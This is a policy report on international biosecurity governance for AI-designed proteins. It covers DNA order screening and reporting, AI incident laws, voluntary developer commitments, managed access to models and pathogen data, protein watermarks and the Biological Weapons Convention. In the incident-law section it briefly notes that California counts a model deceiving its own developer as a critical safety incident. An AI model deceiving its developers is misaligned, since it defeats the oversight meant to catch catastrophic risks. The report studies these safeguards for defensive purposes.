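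The process worked well partly because of who found the weakness. Horvitz had worked with the White House science office and could reach the heads of DNA companies directly. A doctoral student in Nairobi or Wuhan who made the same discovery might not know whom to contact, and an unsolicited email about a biosecurity flaw could easily go unanswered. Alexanian wants IBBIS to set up a permanent channel so that, before a paper comes out, AI developers can warn the people who need to respond. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium's board, would like researchers to repeat such a study every six months, since the AI tools used in this one were already two years old when it appeared.

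### A suspicious DNA order

Suppliers are responsible for spotting and refusing suspicious orders, and governments for finding out who is behind them, but the reporting that should connect the two is poorly developed. Carter and colleagues found agreement on five customer-screening practices, and reporting to the authorities is not one of them. Beal and Alexanian add that in most countries the main means of enforcement is export control. Export law can penalise a supplier for shipping a controlled sequence abroad without a licence, but not for refusing a suspicious order without reporting it, because nothing has been exported.

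American practice on reporting has been the most specific. Under the 2024 framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) advised companies to draw up criteria for refusing an order and to report flagged orders to the authorities. Where appropriate, companies would report to the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. This was practical for a company in Boston, but a supplier in Munich has no local field office. The FBI does, however, post staff to many American embassies.

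NSTM-6 requires both the supplier and the verified screener to report to the authorities. According to NTI, the screener will report flagged orders, and the supplier will report any concern it cannot resolve. A supplier could therefore no longer keep a flagged order from the authorities to avoid upsetting a good customer. NIST will set the deadlines and procedures.

The number of reports will depend on what counts as a flagged order. If every flag produced a report, Tool A in the earlier example of 100,000 orders would send the authorities 20,078 reports, only 98 of them about sequences of concern. Tool B would send 1,087. Even among those 98 orders, nearly all would come from legitimate scientists, because vaccine and diagnostics laboratories routinely order such sequences. If a person reviewed each match before it was reported, the authorities would have far fewer reports to read but would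 depend on the reviewer's judgement. NIST could ask for immediate reports on a short list of the most dangerous sequences and reports after review for everything else.

The EU's proposed Biotech Act relies more on the supplier's judgement. Businesses would report suspicious transactions to contact points in the member states. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission argues that "divergent or absent national rules" on screening weaken prevention and raise costs.

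The EU already has a similar system for chemicals used to make explosives. Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours to the contact point of the member state where it was made or attempted. That location is obvious for a sale in a shop, but less so when a laboratory in Poland orders online from a company in Germany. The Biotech Act's negotiators could avoid this problem by having suppliers report to the contact point in their own country, which would then inform the one in the customer's country.

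### When customer and supplier are in different countries

Neither system deals properly with orders that cross the EU's or America's outer borders. For example, an American supplier might refuse an order from a customer in France because it cannot establish what the DNA is for, and report the order to the FBI. FBI agents have no power to question anyone in France, so they would have to involve the French police. An informal call through a liaison officer may take a day, but the formal request for legal assistance that prosecutors usually need to obtain evidence for a trial can take months. Neither NTI nor CITI Program mentions a duty to inform the customer's government.

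In the opposite case, a private American company with no federal funding orders from a German supplier. NSTM-6 does not cover the purchase. If the Biotech Act is in force, the supplier reports to a German contact point, whose staff must decide whether the matter is serious enough to pass to the United States. If the supplier's country has no screening rules, there may be no office to receive a report. In every case, the customer can approach another supplier long before any official has made contact.

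Banks have dealt with the same problem for decades. They report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, and more than 170 such units exchange information over a secure network run by the Egmont Group, an international association founded in 1995. The unit that supplies information controls how the recipient may use it, which makes countries more willing to share. DNA contact points could adopt the same rule. They should also guard against over-reporting, the main failing of the banking system, in which companies afraid of penalties file more reports than investigators can read.

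### Incidents and dangerous capabilities in AI models

Laws that require reports about AI models apply to developers of the largest general-purpose systems. The table compares the three most relevant of these laws.

| | Who must report | What they report | To whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure | AI Office, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
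| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Safety incidents | State government, within 72 hours |

The EU code of practice and California's law differ in which incidents they cover as well as in their deadlines. If someone stole the weights of a leading American model, a developer that had signed the EU code would have five days to tell the AI Office. Under California's law, the theft would be a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury. But California's definition is wider in another way: it includes a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely,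 even if nobody has been harmed yet.

A dangerous capability that a developer finds in its own tests is usually not an incident, because nothing has happened, so authorities learn of it by other routes. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model in Europe, and California requires its largest developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. South Korea requires operators of models above its 10^26 threshold to send their safety results to the science ministry. China's generative AI measures require services offered to the public to report illegal content and illegal use, but not capabilities discovered in testing.

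None of these duties applies to a university group with a protein design model, because such models are too small, too specialised or both. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also exempted academic research at accredited universities. An American university must report significant accidents with engineered DNA to the National Institutes of Health, normally within 30 days. If a protein injured someone in the laboratory, the university would therefore have to report the accident, but not that a model had proposed the protein.

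Academic developers also have no obvious place to send a voluntary report. Signatories of the 2024 protein design commitments promised to report concerns, but a developer with a worrying test result would have to choose among a funder, a university biosafety officer, a government AI institute and the police. The proposed Biotech Act would help a little by creating an expert group that could receive such a warning and issue an alert. Telling the makers of screening software would be more useful, because they can adjust their tools to recognise what a model produces even after its release. A report about a protein design model may therefore belong in the same channel as a report about a screening weakness.

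### What stops people from sharing

Even people who want to report may find that other laws, written for different purposes, stand in the way.

Confidentiality is the most common worry. A DNA order can reveal a drug that a company has not yet announced or patented, and most suppliers promise to keep orders secret. A report about a faulty screening tool can also help competitors sell their own tools. Suppliers can change their contracts to allow reports to the authorities, but customers will want to know who else can read the reports.

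**Data protection** law applies when a report identifies a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU, and a demand from an American agency is not normally sufficient grounds for one. The regulation allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but regulators regard this as an exception and would be unlikely to let suppliers rely on it to send customer names routinely to the FBI. Agreements between police forces provide a better basis. A German supplier could report to its national contact point, which would pass the name to American police under the existing agreement on law enforcement data. The law is much less of an obstacle to reporting a software flaw, because the report need not name anyone except the person making it.

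Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other. Suppliers can safely share facts about a weakness or a type of fraud if they leave out prices and business plans. A shared list of refused customers is riskier. If every large supplier turned away the same laboratory because it was on the list, competition authorities might see a collective boycott, and one mistaken entry could leave an honest scientist unable to buy DNA anywhere. Each supplier should therefore decide for itself whether to refuse a customer, and laboratories need a way to correct mistaken entries.

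**Export controls** can cover the technical content of a report. A confidential warning is unpublished, so the exemption for published research does not apply, and a company may need legal advice before sending it to a foreign competitor. Cybersecurity researchers had the same problem after 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, added technology for intrusion software to its lists. They complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. In 2017 the group exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents, and the United States adopted the exemption in 2021. Governments could write a similar exemption for reports of weaknesses in biosecurity safeguards.

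Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about vulnerabilities in their network products within two days of learning of them. The same rules forbid anyone to give unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether DNA screening software counts as a network product. If it does, a scientist in Shenzhen could report a flaw in an American screening tool to its maker but not to IBBIS. A Chinese supplier that learned of a weakness in its own software might also have to inform the government before its foreign partners had finished their repairs, which would make those partners more reluctant to share information.

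Liability discourages both suppliers and researchers from reporting problems. A supplier that wrongly accuses a customer may face a claim for defamation or breach of contract. A supplier that admits to shipping an order it should have stopped could lose its place on the American list of approved suppliers. Researchers who test a company's safeguards without permission may breach its terms of use or even computer crime law. Alexanian notes that security researchers still complain of mistreatment after trying to report flaws responsibly, although cybersecurity has had far longer than biology to develop norms for reporting.

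The last obstacle is that a report may contain dangerous details. A full description of an unrepaired weakness would help a malicious buyer, so each additional reader adds some risk. But the engineer who has to repair the software needs enough detail to act on. The Microsoft-led group first gave the details to a few people, and informed the wider industry only when it could also supply the repair.

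### Who should host a shared channel

*Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes a "safe harbor" network in which American DNA suppliers could exchange information, with protection for those who share. It argues that suppliers now have to interpret guidance, assess risks and identify threats largely on their own, and that a network would also let officials test new rules before imposing them. A purely American network would suit suspicious orders within the United States, but software weaknesses affect suppliers everywhere, so the network would need foreign members or a link to an international body.

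A government agency is well suited to handling reports about customers, because it can investigate and keep police information secure. It is a poor choice for reports about weaknesses, because a foreign company would have reason to wonder whether the agency would keep its report for intelligence use. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence purposes, and other governments may do the same less formally.

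The suppliers' consortium has the technical knowledge and has already distributed one repair. But it represents the companies whose failures the reports would describe, and it leaves out most small suppliers. IBBIS is more independent and already stores the restricted data from the 2025 study. It also has a conflict of interest, because it would receive reports about weaknesses in the free screening tool it maintains. An outside panel could handle those reports. IBBIS also has no power to make anyone act. An endowment like Microsoft's would protect the reporting channel from a change in donors' priorities.

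The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a set of recommendations from a January 2025 meeting of protein designers and biosecurity specialists, calls for lasting forums between scientists and policy practitioners. Members of such a forum could agree in advance which weaknesses are urgent and who needs to be told about them. Because a serious weakness may need an answer within hours, someone also has to be on duty to respond.

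### Lessons from cybersecurity and aviation

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988, is the oldest body for coordinating software repairs. When it receives a report of a flaw, it finds every affected company and gives them time to repair it. By default it publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not they have finished. Without a deadline, companies have little reason to hurry to fix a problem that the public doesn't know about.

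Automatic publication would be too dangerous for a serious weakness in DNA screening, but a deadline could still work if missing it led to a different penalty. After 45 days, for instance, the host could inform NIST and its foreign counterparts, which could suspend the tool's certificate until the maker fixed the weakness. Customers would learn of the suspension but not the reason for it. Even this would remove some of the uncertainty that Monrad and colleagues want to preserve. Regulators could reduce the problem by making suppliers switch to another certified tool before the regulators announce the suspension.

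Cybersecurity also has a simple method for controlling who reads a report. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender marks information red, amber, green or clear. Only the named recipients may see red information. They may share amber information with people in their organisations who need it, green with the wider professional community, and clear with anyone. The labels have no legal force, so the system relies on excluding people who break the rules. That works in a small community whose members need each other's warnings, but it may work less well between companies whose governments regard each other as rivals.

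The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 because Congress did not renew the law on time. A DNA network would need a law without an expiry date, or at least contracts that let members stop sharing at short notice.

Aviation is a better guide to handling honest mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report errors and near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then publish warnings about recurring hazards. The aviation regulator waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

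DNA suppliers could use a similar arrangement for orders that they shipped and later realised they should have refused. The US health department, which will maintain the list of approved suppliers, could agree not to remove a company for a first mistake if the company reported it promptly, tried to recover the DNA and corrected the cause. The supplier would still have to tell the police about the customer. Like the pilots' reports, these would show how errors happen but not how often, because nobody can know how many go unreported. Suppliers would also be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few large suppliers, and colleagues may recognise a company from the details of its report.

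### A possible division of the work

Each kind of report faces such different obstacles that a single database for all of them would be a mistake. It would hold customers' names as well as software flaws, so the strictest privacy and security rules would apply to everything in it. The arrangement in the table would keep the records separate. For people who don't know where to send a report, a single public address that forwards it to the right place would be enough.

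| | Software weakness or dangerous model capability | Suspicious order | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Neutral body such as IBBIS | National contact points, linked to each other | AI regulators and government AI institutes |
| What the report contains | Tool or model, version, severity, state of the repair; evidence held separately | Customer, type of sequence, reason for concern | Model, harm, likely cause, action taken |
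| First readers | Those who can make the repair | Police in the supplier's and customer's countries | The regulator that receives the report |
| Later readers | All suppliers, once a repair exists | Other suppliers, as a general warning without names | Other regulators, then the public in summary |
| Protection for the person reporting | No legal action over good-faith testing | No liability for an honest mistake | Whistleblower law; confidential treatment |

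People who report problems most need protection when their employer would prefer silence. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and California's law protects employees of frontier developers who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks. Neither was designed for a doctoral student who thinks a supervisor is about to release an unsafe protein model. Universities could give students and visiting researchers the same protection as staff, and funders could make this a condition of grants in every country where they fund research.

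Software weaknesses are the best place to start. The reports don't need to include customer data, suppliers in rival countries share an interest in fixing the weaknesses, and the 2025 case provides a procedure to copy. The host could begin with a drill, sending a practice warning to every supplier it can find and asking each to confirm receipt and install a dummy update. The results would show which countries the channel fails to reach and how long a real fix would take to reach suppliers.

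## Researchers' commitments and access rules for models and data

Hardly any laws apply to a protein design while it is still a text file, so the safety of a new model depends mostly on its developers. Many leading developers have promised in writing to assess their models and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. These promises apply wherever the developers work, but nobody enforces them. Access rules attached to a model or dataset can be easier to enforce, because a user who fails the checks does not get the file.

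### From the Seattle summit to the 2024 commitments

The commitments grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design hosted in Seattle on 25 October 2023. Protein designers met with research funders, science publishers, specialists in cybersecurity and DNA screening, and officials from the White House science office. According to its *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the institute agreed to help write voluntary guidelines and expected government oversight to require "global coordination across multiple jurisdictions".

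On 8 March 2024, protein designers published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, a statement with ten commitments.

Three of the ten commitments matter most for international work. Signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that can show they follow industry-standard screening. China has no screening rule, so this promise may be all that obliges signatories there to use such a supplier. But the industry standard is a weak test, since almost all the consortium members in the trial filled orders from a fictitious customer.

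Signatories also promise to keep evaluating their software and to reduce "all meaningful safety and security risks". The statement suggests testing a model before release and limiting the release if a serious risk remains. It does not define "meaningful", and it warns against overstating risks to justify restrictions on open science.

The third promise is to report worrying research practices, such as an intention to use protein design for harm. The statement mentions "appropriate authorities" but does not name any.

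The other commitments include helping in disease outbreaks, reviewing the field's risks at regular secure meetings and teaching the principles to students. Each signatory decides how to carry them out. The statement sets no deadlines or penalties and requires no progress reports.

### Who signed

Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) counted 154 people from 28 countries a week after the launch. This included some, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom the organisers now list separately as supporters. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* counts over 170 scientists who lead research teams, and the April 2025 list has 186 signatories.

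About 105 of the 186 signatories (56%) have an American affiliation. Britain has 16, Germany nine, France and Canada seven each, and China six. None lists an affiliation in Africa or South Asia, although the supporters include several African public health specialists. The small number of Chinese signatories is the most serious gap, given China's large share of biological AI models.

The signatories have more influence than their number suggests, because many developers build on a few existing models. Of the 253 adapted models in Epoch AI's database, 58 are based on ESM-2. Two of ESM-2's main developers, Zeming Lin and Alexander Rives, signed, as did leading developers of RFdiffusion and Evo 2. If these developers assess their models carefully before release, many later projects benefit.

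The signatories joined as individuals, and UW Medicine points out that a signature does not imply an employer's endorsement. This made signing easy, but employers often control purchasing and software releases. *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), a policy from the drug company Generate:Biomedicines, notes that several senior staff signed as individuals, which does not commit the company.

### The 2025 workshop

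In January 2025, Rosetta Commons, a network of protein modelling laboratories, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, brought scientists and policymakers together in Washington. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a public event followed by a workshop on AI oversight, ethics and security.

*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published by the organisers in June 2025, recommends lasting forums for scientists and policymakers, DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, and better assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools. The recommendation on assessment addresses a weakness in the 2024 statement, under which developers should evaluate their models although the field has no agreed method for doing so. The recommended actions are also voluntary.

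### Evidence of compliance

Epoch AI's survey covers models released since September 2024, six months after the commitments, so it provides a rough test of them. Only 2.5% of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had documented tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of the models in both groups were large general-purpose language models. Those proportions imply that only about a dozen biology-specific models, including Evo 2, had a documented assessment.

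Safeguards were similarly rare, at 3.2% of all models. About 17 biology-specific models had them. For most of these, developers applied safety techniques after the main training, and for about a third, they filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data.

Epoch AI selected the models from about 34,000 papers in academic databases. People checked every entry that reported a safeguard, so the survey probably contains few false positives. However, the language models used to read the papers may have missed some safeguards, and the survey did not test whether the safeguards worked.

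*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes an earlier Epoch AI survey that found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The earlier survey favoured prominent models, so the two samples are too different to show a trend, but they give no sign of a large improvement.

Signatories may have kept their promises despite the low figures. A scientist who considered a harmless model's risks but wrote nothing down would have kept the commitment, yet the survey would record no assessment. Neither survey reports signatories' models separately. Researchers could do so with little effort, by comparing models that signatories released before and after March 2024 with similar models from other developers. Universities could check the promise about DNA suppliers against their own purchasing records.

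Some developers do considerably more than average to address misuse risks. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of published statements and practices. According to its entry on AlphaFold 3, the model's developers acknowledged the dual-use risk, consulted more than 50 specialists and tested the model for misuse. A large company can afford such work much more easily than a university group.

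### Wide reach, little force

The commitments' main advantage over law is that scientists in rival countries could agree on them quickly. The text appeared less than five months after the summit, and Chinese and American scientists signed the same version. Governments would probably have needed years to negotiate an equivalent. The commitments also provide a common basis for working together to people who already share an aim.

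Researchers' commitments do not bind anyone who chose not to sign them, and signatories who ignore them face no consequence beyond their colleagues' disapproval. The June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening suggests that many leaders in the field no longer think promises are enough, at least for DNA orders.

Funders could give the commitments more force. GeekWire compared the drafting of the commitments with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. Those guidelines gained force in 1976, when NIH made its own version a condition of its grants. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) offers a similar route. Its members promise to review biosecurity before awarding money and to check afterwards whether researchers follow good practice. A foundation could therefore require a risk assessment from a grantee in any country, including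 one with no AI law. The compact is voluntary, but a grantee who breaks a funder's conditions can lose money.

Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes CEPI's AI platform for vaccine development, whose biosecurity practices will be based on the commitments in the 2024 statement. Users will sign legal agreements, and those who want riskier tools or data will face stricter checks.

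### Managed access to models

A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request, but Chan and colleagues note that biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse anything. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on controls outside the model. Built-in safeguards are also unreliable after an open release, because users can then change the model.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose sorting tools into four risk levels and matching the checks on users to the level. Developers can apply lighter checks when they offer a tool through a web service, because they keep the weights and can monitor use.

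| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a web service |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: medium | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4: high | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

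A developer can identify a user through simple checks, such as confirming an email address and an institution. It might hold a video call and look at the person's publications to establish their reason for access. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents and contact a colleague. DNA suppliers already use similar checks on customers.

Much of protein design would face few restrictions. The report assigns level 1 to a model that predicts whether proteins will interact, and level 2 to a broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation. But developers would rate their own tools without an established method, so two developers could place similar models at different levels. The framework is also based on fairly limited experience, mainly six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop.

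Licence terms can require a model's recipients to follow these rules. At level 2, recipients could pass the file only to other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not pass it on at all. If the model in the enzyme project were at level 2, the British company would have to follow the same access rules as the American university, even though Britain has no AI statute. But enforcing a licence against a foreign laboratory is slow and expensive, and it cannot undo a leak. Offering the model through a web service prevents users from leaking the file, because they never receive it.

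A web service can also check users' requests. Yassif and colleagues describe an NTI prototype for models that design proteins to bind a chosen target. The prototype compares the submitted target with potentially harmful ones before the model produces a design. Checking the target is easier than judging an unfamiliar protein afterwards, but the prototype still needs a better database and covers only one kind of tool.

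Companies already use parts of this approach. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate trusted-user programmes for their life sciences products, so approval by one company does not give a scientist access to the other's tools. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for whether AI systems refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that nobody has systematically deployed institution-based verification for AI biosecurity.

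### Five levels for new pathogen data

Controls on data can take effect before anyone trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to how much the data could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

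| Level | Access rule | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Records of use, limits on the rate of requests, a stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | The above, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Approval of each use | The above, plus work inside a secure computing environment |
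| BDL-4 | Screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and records of where data came from |

The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0. The enzyme project's 20,000 measurements would face no restriction, and neither would most of the data protein designers use. At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure environment and receive only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they could not take its weights out. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England's OpenSAFELY system, though not to train very large AI models.

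The proposal has some experimental support. ESM3 and Evo 2 both performed worse on related tasks when viral data was left out of their training. Later training on such data improved Evo 2's performance, which suggests that leaving data out gives limited protection if others can easily obtain it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know which types of data matter most. If models can learn dangerous abilities from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, the levels will need revision.

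In the United States, an independent board would write the classification rules, which would apply to privately funded scientists too. Scientists would classify their planned data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at NIH, where committees can take months to decide on access to genetic data and applicants have little chance of appeal. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

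Existing public data would stay public, so the levels would gain importance only gradually, as laboratories produce better measurements. They would also need wide international adoption, because anyone could use a copy published in a country without restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries to agree because none benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. That may be optimistic, since governments also see biological data as a commercial and military asset.

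The strictest controls could create legal conflicts. The EU's data protection law gives special protection to biometric data, so a European scientist might be unable to use an American environment that required facial recognition. Countries could agree on the level of identity assurance required and let each host choose how to verify identity.

### Who should verify a foreign user

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A developer in Seattle may recognise a large British university but know nothing about a new biotechnology company in Ghana. An automated check for a university email address would reject many honest users.

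The user's own institution is better informed, but it may be reluctant to question a scientist who brings in grants. A national or regional body could accredit institutions, and developers abroad could accept its decisions, much as countries could recognise each other's inspections of DNA suppliers. Genetics already has a technical model for this in the Passport standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which lets one database accept a researcher's identity and permissions from another.

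CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office held a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user to take local circumstances into account, under representative and transparent governance. For example, a panel with African members could accept a reference from a public health laboratory for a scientist with few publications.

Users also need to trust the host. People interviewed for the NTI framework said that some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers fear funding cuts or intimidation if they identify themselves. An independent host, or several regional hosts using the same rules, would reduce these concerns.

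Carter and Butchello's checks do not include nationality, which is a poor guide to individual risk. A nationality rule would exclude an Iranian vaccine researcher at a German university but admit a dangerous citizen of a friendly country. The FBI, for instance, attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an American government scientist. A government might still want such a rule because a hostile state could use its scientists to obtain a model, and nationality is easier to check than intentions.

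An applicant's affiliation, purpose and local oversight are more relevant to safety. Developers must still obey sanctions and export law, which may rule out some recipients, but they should check this separately. Rejected applicants would then know whether the law barred them or the developer had doubts about the project, which better evidence might resolve.

### The open-science objection

Many scientists object to access controls because open models, which any laboratory can check and adapt, have helped protein design advance quickly. Most journals and many funders also expect researchers to share their data and software, although *Science* made an exception for the 2025 study of screening software. Some prominent new models have no restrictions. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) reports that ESMFold2, released in May, is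 fully open source, with no limits on commercial use.

Supporters of managed access reply that a laboratory without powerful computers or specialist programmers may get more from a well-run web service than from openly released model weights. But it would then depend on a foreign host that could raise its prices, close the service or see unpublished research ideas in users' queries. A laboratory with its own copy of the weights can keep working whatever the developer does.

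Managed access also requires developers to pay for computing, legal advice and staff to check users, and university groups often lose the people who maintain their software. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide cheap hosting for developers who follow suitable procedures. Without such help, a small group might not release its model, which would be worse for science than requiring users to complete a short application form.

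The objection is persuasive for the great majority of protein design models, which should stay open. It is weaker for the few tools with serious potential for misuse, because a developer can relax a restriction later but cannot undo a mistaken open release. For these tools, hosts could offer free access to scientists in poorer countries, set deadlines for decisions and allow appeals. They could also publish approval rates and waiting times by country, which would show whether the system was unfair.

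The evidence and proposals come from a small group of connected people and organizations. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio paid for Epoch AI's surveys and the NTI framework and is working with CEPI on its platform, and Sarah Carter co-wrote both the NTI and CEPI accounts. These ties do not make the findings wrong, but the case would be stronger if critics of managed access and researchers in poorer countries tested them.

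### Watermarks in designed proteins

Access rules control who uses a model, but a DNA supplier in another country sees only the finished sequence. The supplier could use a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, to identify which model produced the sequence. Academic groups proposed such methods first. *FoldMark* (2024) described a watermark intended to protect both copyright and biosecurity, and *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) described one that carries over from designed DNA to the protein it encodes.

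*SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's method for marking AI-designed proteins in September. The method makes small, calculated choices among amino acids while the model is writing a sequence. A simpler scheme than DeepMind's shows the principle. Suppose a secret key marks half of the amino acids as favoured at each position, and the model picks a favoured one whenever several would work. An unmarked protein of 120 amino acids would have about 60 favoured ones by chance. A marked protein might have 85, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about three in a million. For a protein of 40 amino acids with a similar proportion, the probability is about one in 120, so short proteins are harder to mark reliably.

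A watermark is of little use if it damages the protein. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reports laboratory tests of proteins designed to bind three targets. The watermarked designs succeeded as often as unmarked ones and bound as strongly. These results are encouraging but do not show that the method works equally well for enzymes, whose function can depend on a few exact amino acids. DeepMind called detection near-perfect but gave no rate in its announcement.

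NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that a supplier with the right key could use the mark to confirm that a sequence came from the model the customer named. If that model has good safeguards against misuse, the mark is some assurance that the unfamiliar sequence is safe. A German supplier could check a Danish customer's design from an American model without waiting for the American developer to reply. Archives such as the Protein Data Bank could also use marks to label artificial entries, so that later developers know which of their training data are artificial.

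The assurance a watermark provides depends on the model's other safeguards, which few biological models have. If people can run a watermarking model without checks on their requests, the mark identifies the model but is little evidence that the design is safe. DeepMind acknowledges that resistance to deliberate tampering remains a challenge, and experts told Live Science for *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* that users can remove the current marks. A forged mark could also direct suspicion at an innocent developer in another country.

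A supplier can infer almost nothing from a missing watermark, because natural proteins don't have one and neither do designs from the many models whose developers don't use watermarks. Suppliers that treated every unmarked order as suspicious would delay honest customers, especially those using models from small university groups. Watermarks are therefore better suited to speeding up low-risk orders than to detecting dangerous ones, but marked orders should still go through ordinary screening.

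DeepMind has published its code, which makes it easier for others to join. But if every developer used a different key, suppliers would have to manage hundreds of them, and each copy of a secret key would increase the risk of a leak. A neutral organisation could hold the keys and tell suppliers only whether a mark was valid and which model it came from. Suppliers would also need a common list of models with adequate safeguards. Chinese developers would be more likely to take part if they helped set the criteria for the list.

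## Agreements between governments

Researchers can promise to follow common rules, but only governments can make those rules binding on everyone in their territory. The main treaty on biological weapons is more than fifty years old and has no inspectors, and most government statements on AI have no legal force.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) dates from 1972 and came into force in 1975. Nearly every country has joined. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. An older treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, bans their use.

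The Biological Weapons Convention covers any biological agent or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", if the type or quantity has no peaceful justification. It has no list of forbidden organisms. The ban therefore applies to AI-designed toxins as well as natural ones, and members have confirmed at review conferences that it includes artificially created agents and toxins. A university may make a tiny amount of a toxin to test an antidote, but a government that makes the same toxin for a weapon breaks the treaty.

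Because the treaty's test is purpose, it has stayed current through five decades of new biology, but nobody can tell from a protein design model alone whether its owner is complying. The text does not expressly ban research, and members have never agreed on when research becomes development, so a hostile design that exists only as a file is harder to classify than a finished weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, and Article IV requires each of them to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory, so it applies to university laboratories through national law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also binds all states to keep biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Neither instrument requires developers to assess a model before releasing it. A government could reasonably read the duty to prevent as including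 DNA synthesis screening or checks on the riskiest models, but the convention's members have not agreed on that reading.

### Why it has no verification system

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a support office with a handful of staff, while the treaty banning chemical weapons has an organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors to factories. BWC members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not submit them, and the forms do not cover AI models.

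Negotiators left out inspections partly because the equipment has so many legitimate uses. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that those involved in early efforts at control even considered restricting breweries.

The same fermenters can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme.

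The lack of inspectors has made violations of the Biological Weapons Convention harder to detect and accusations harder to settle. The Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing the convention, and Russia admitted it only in 1992. In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was running weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council voted down its request for an investigation, and there was no standing inspectorate to examine the claim impartially.

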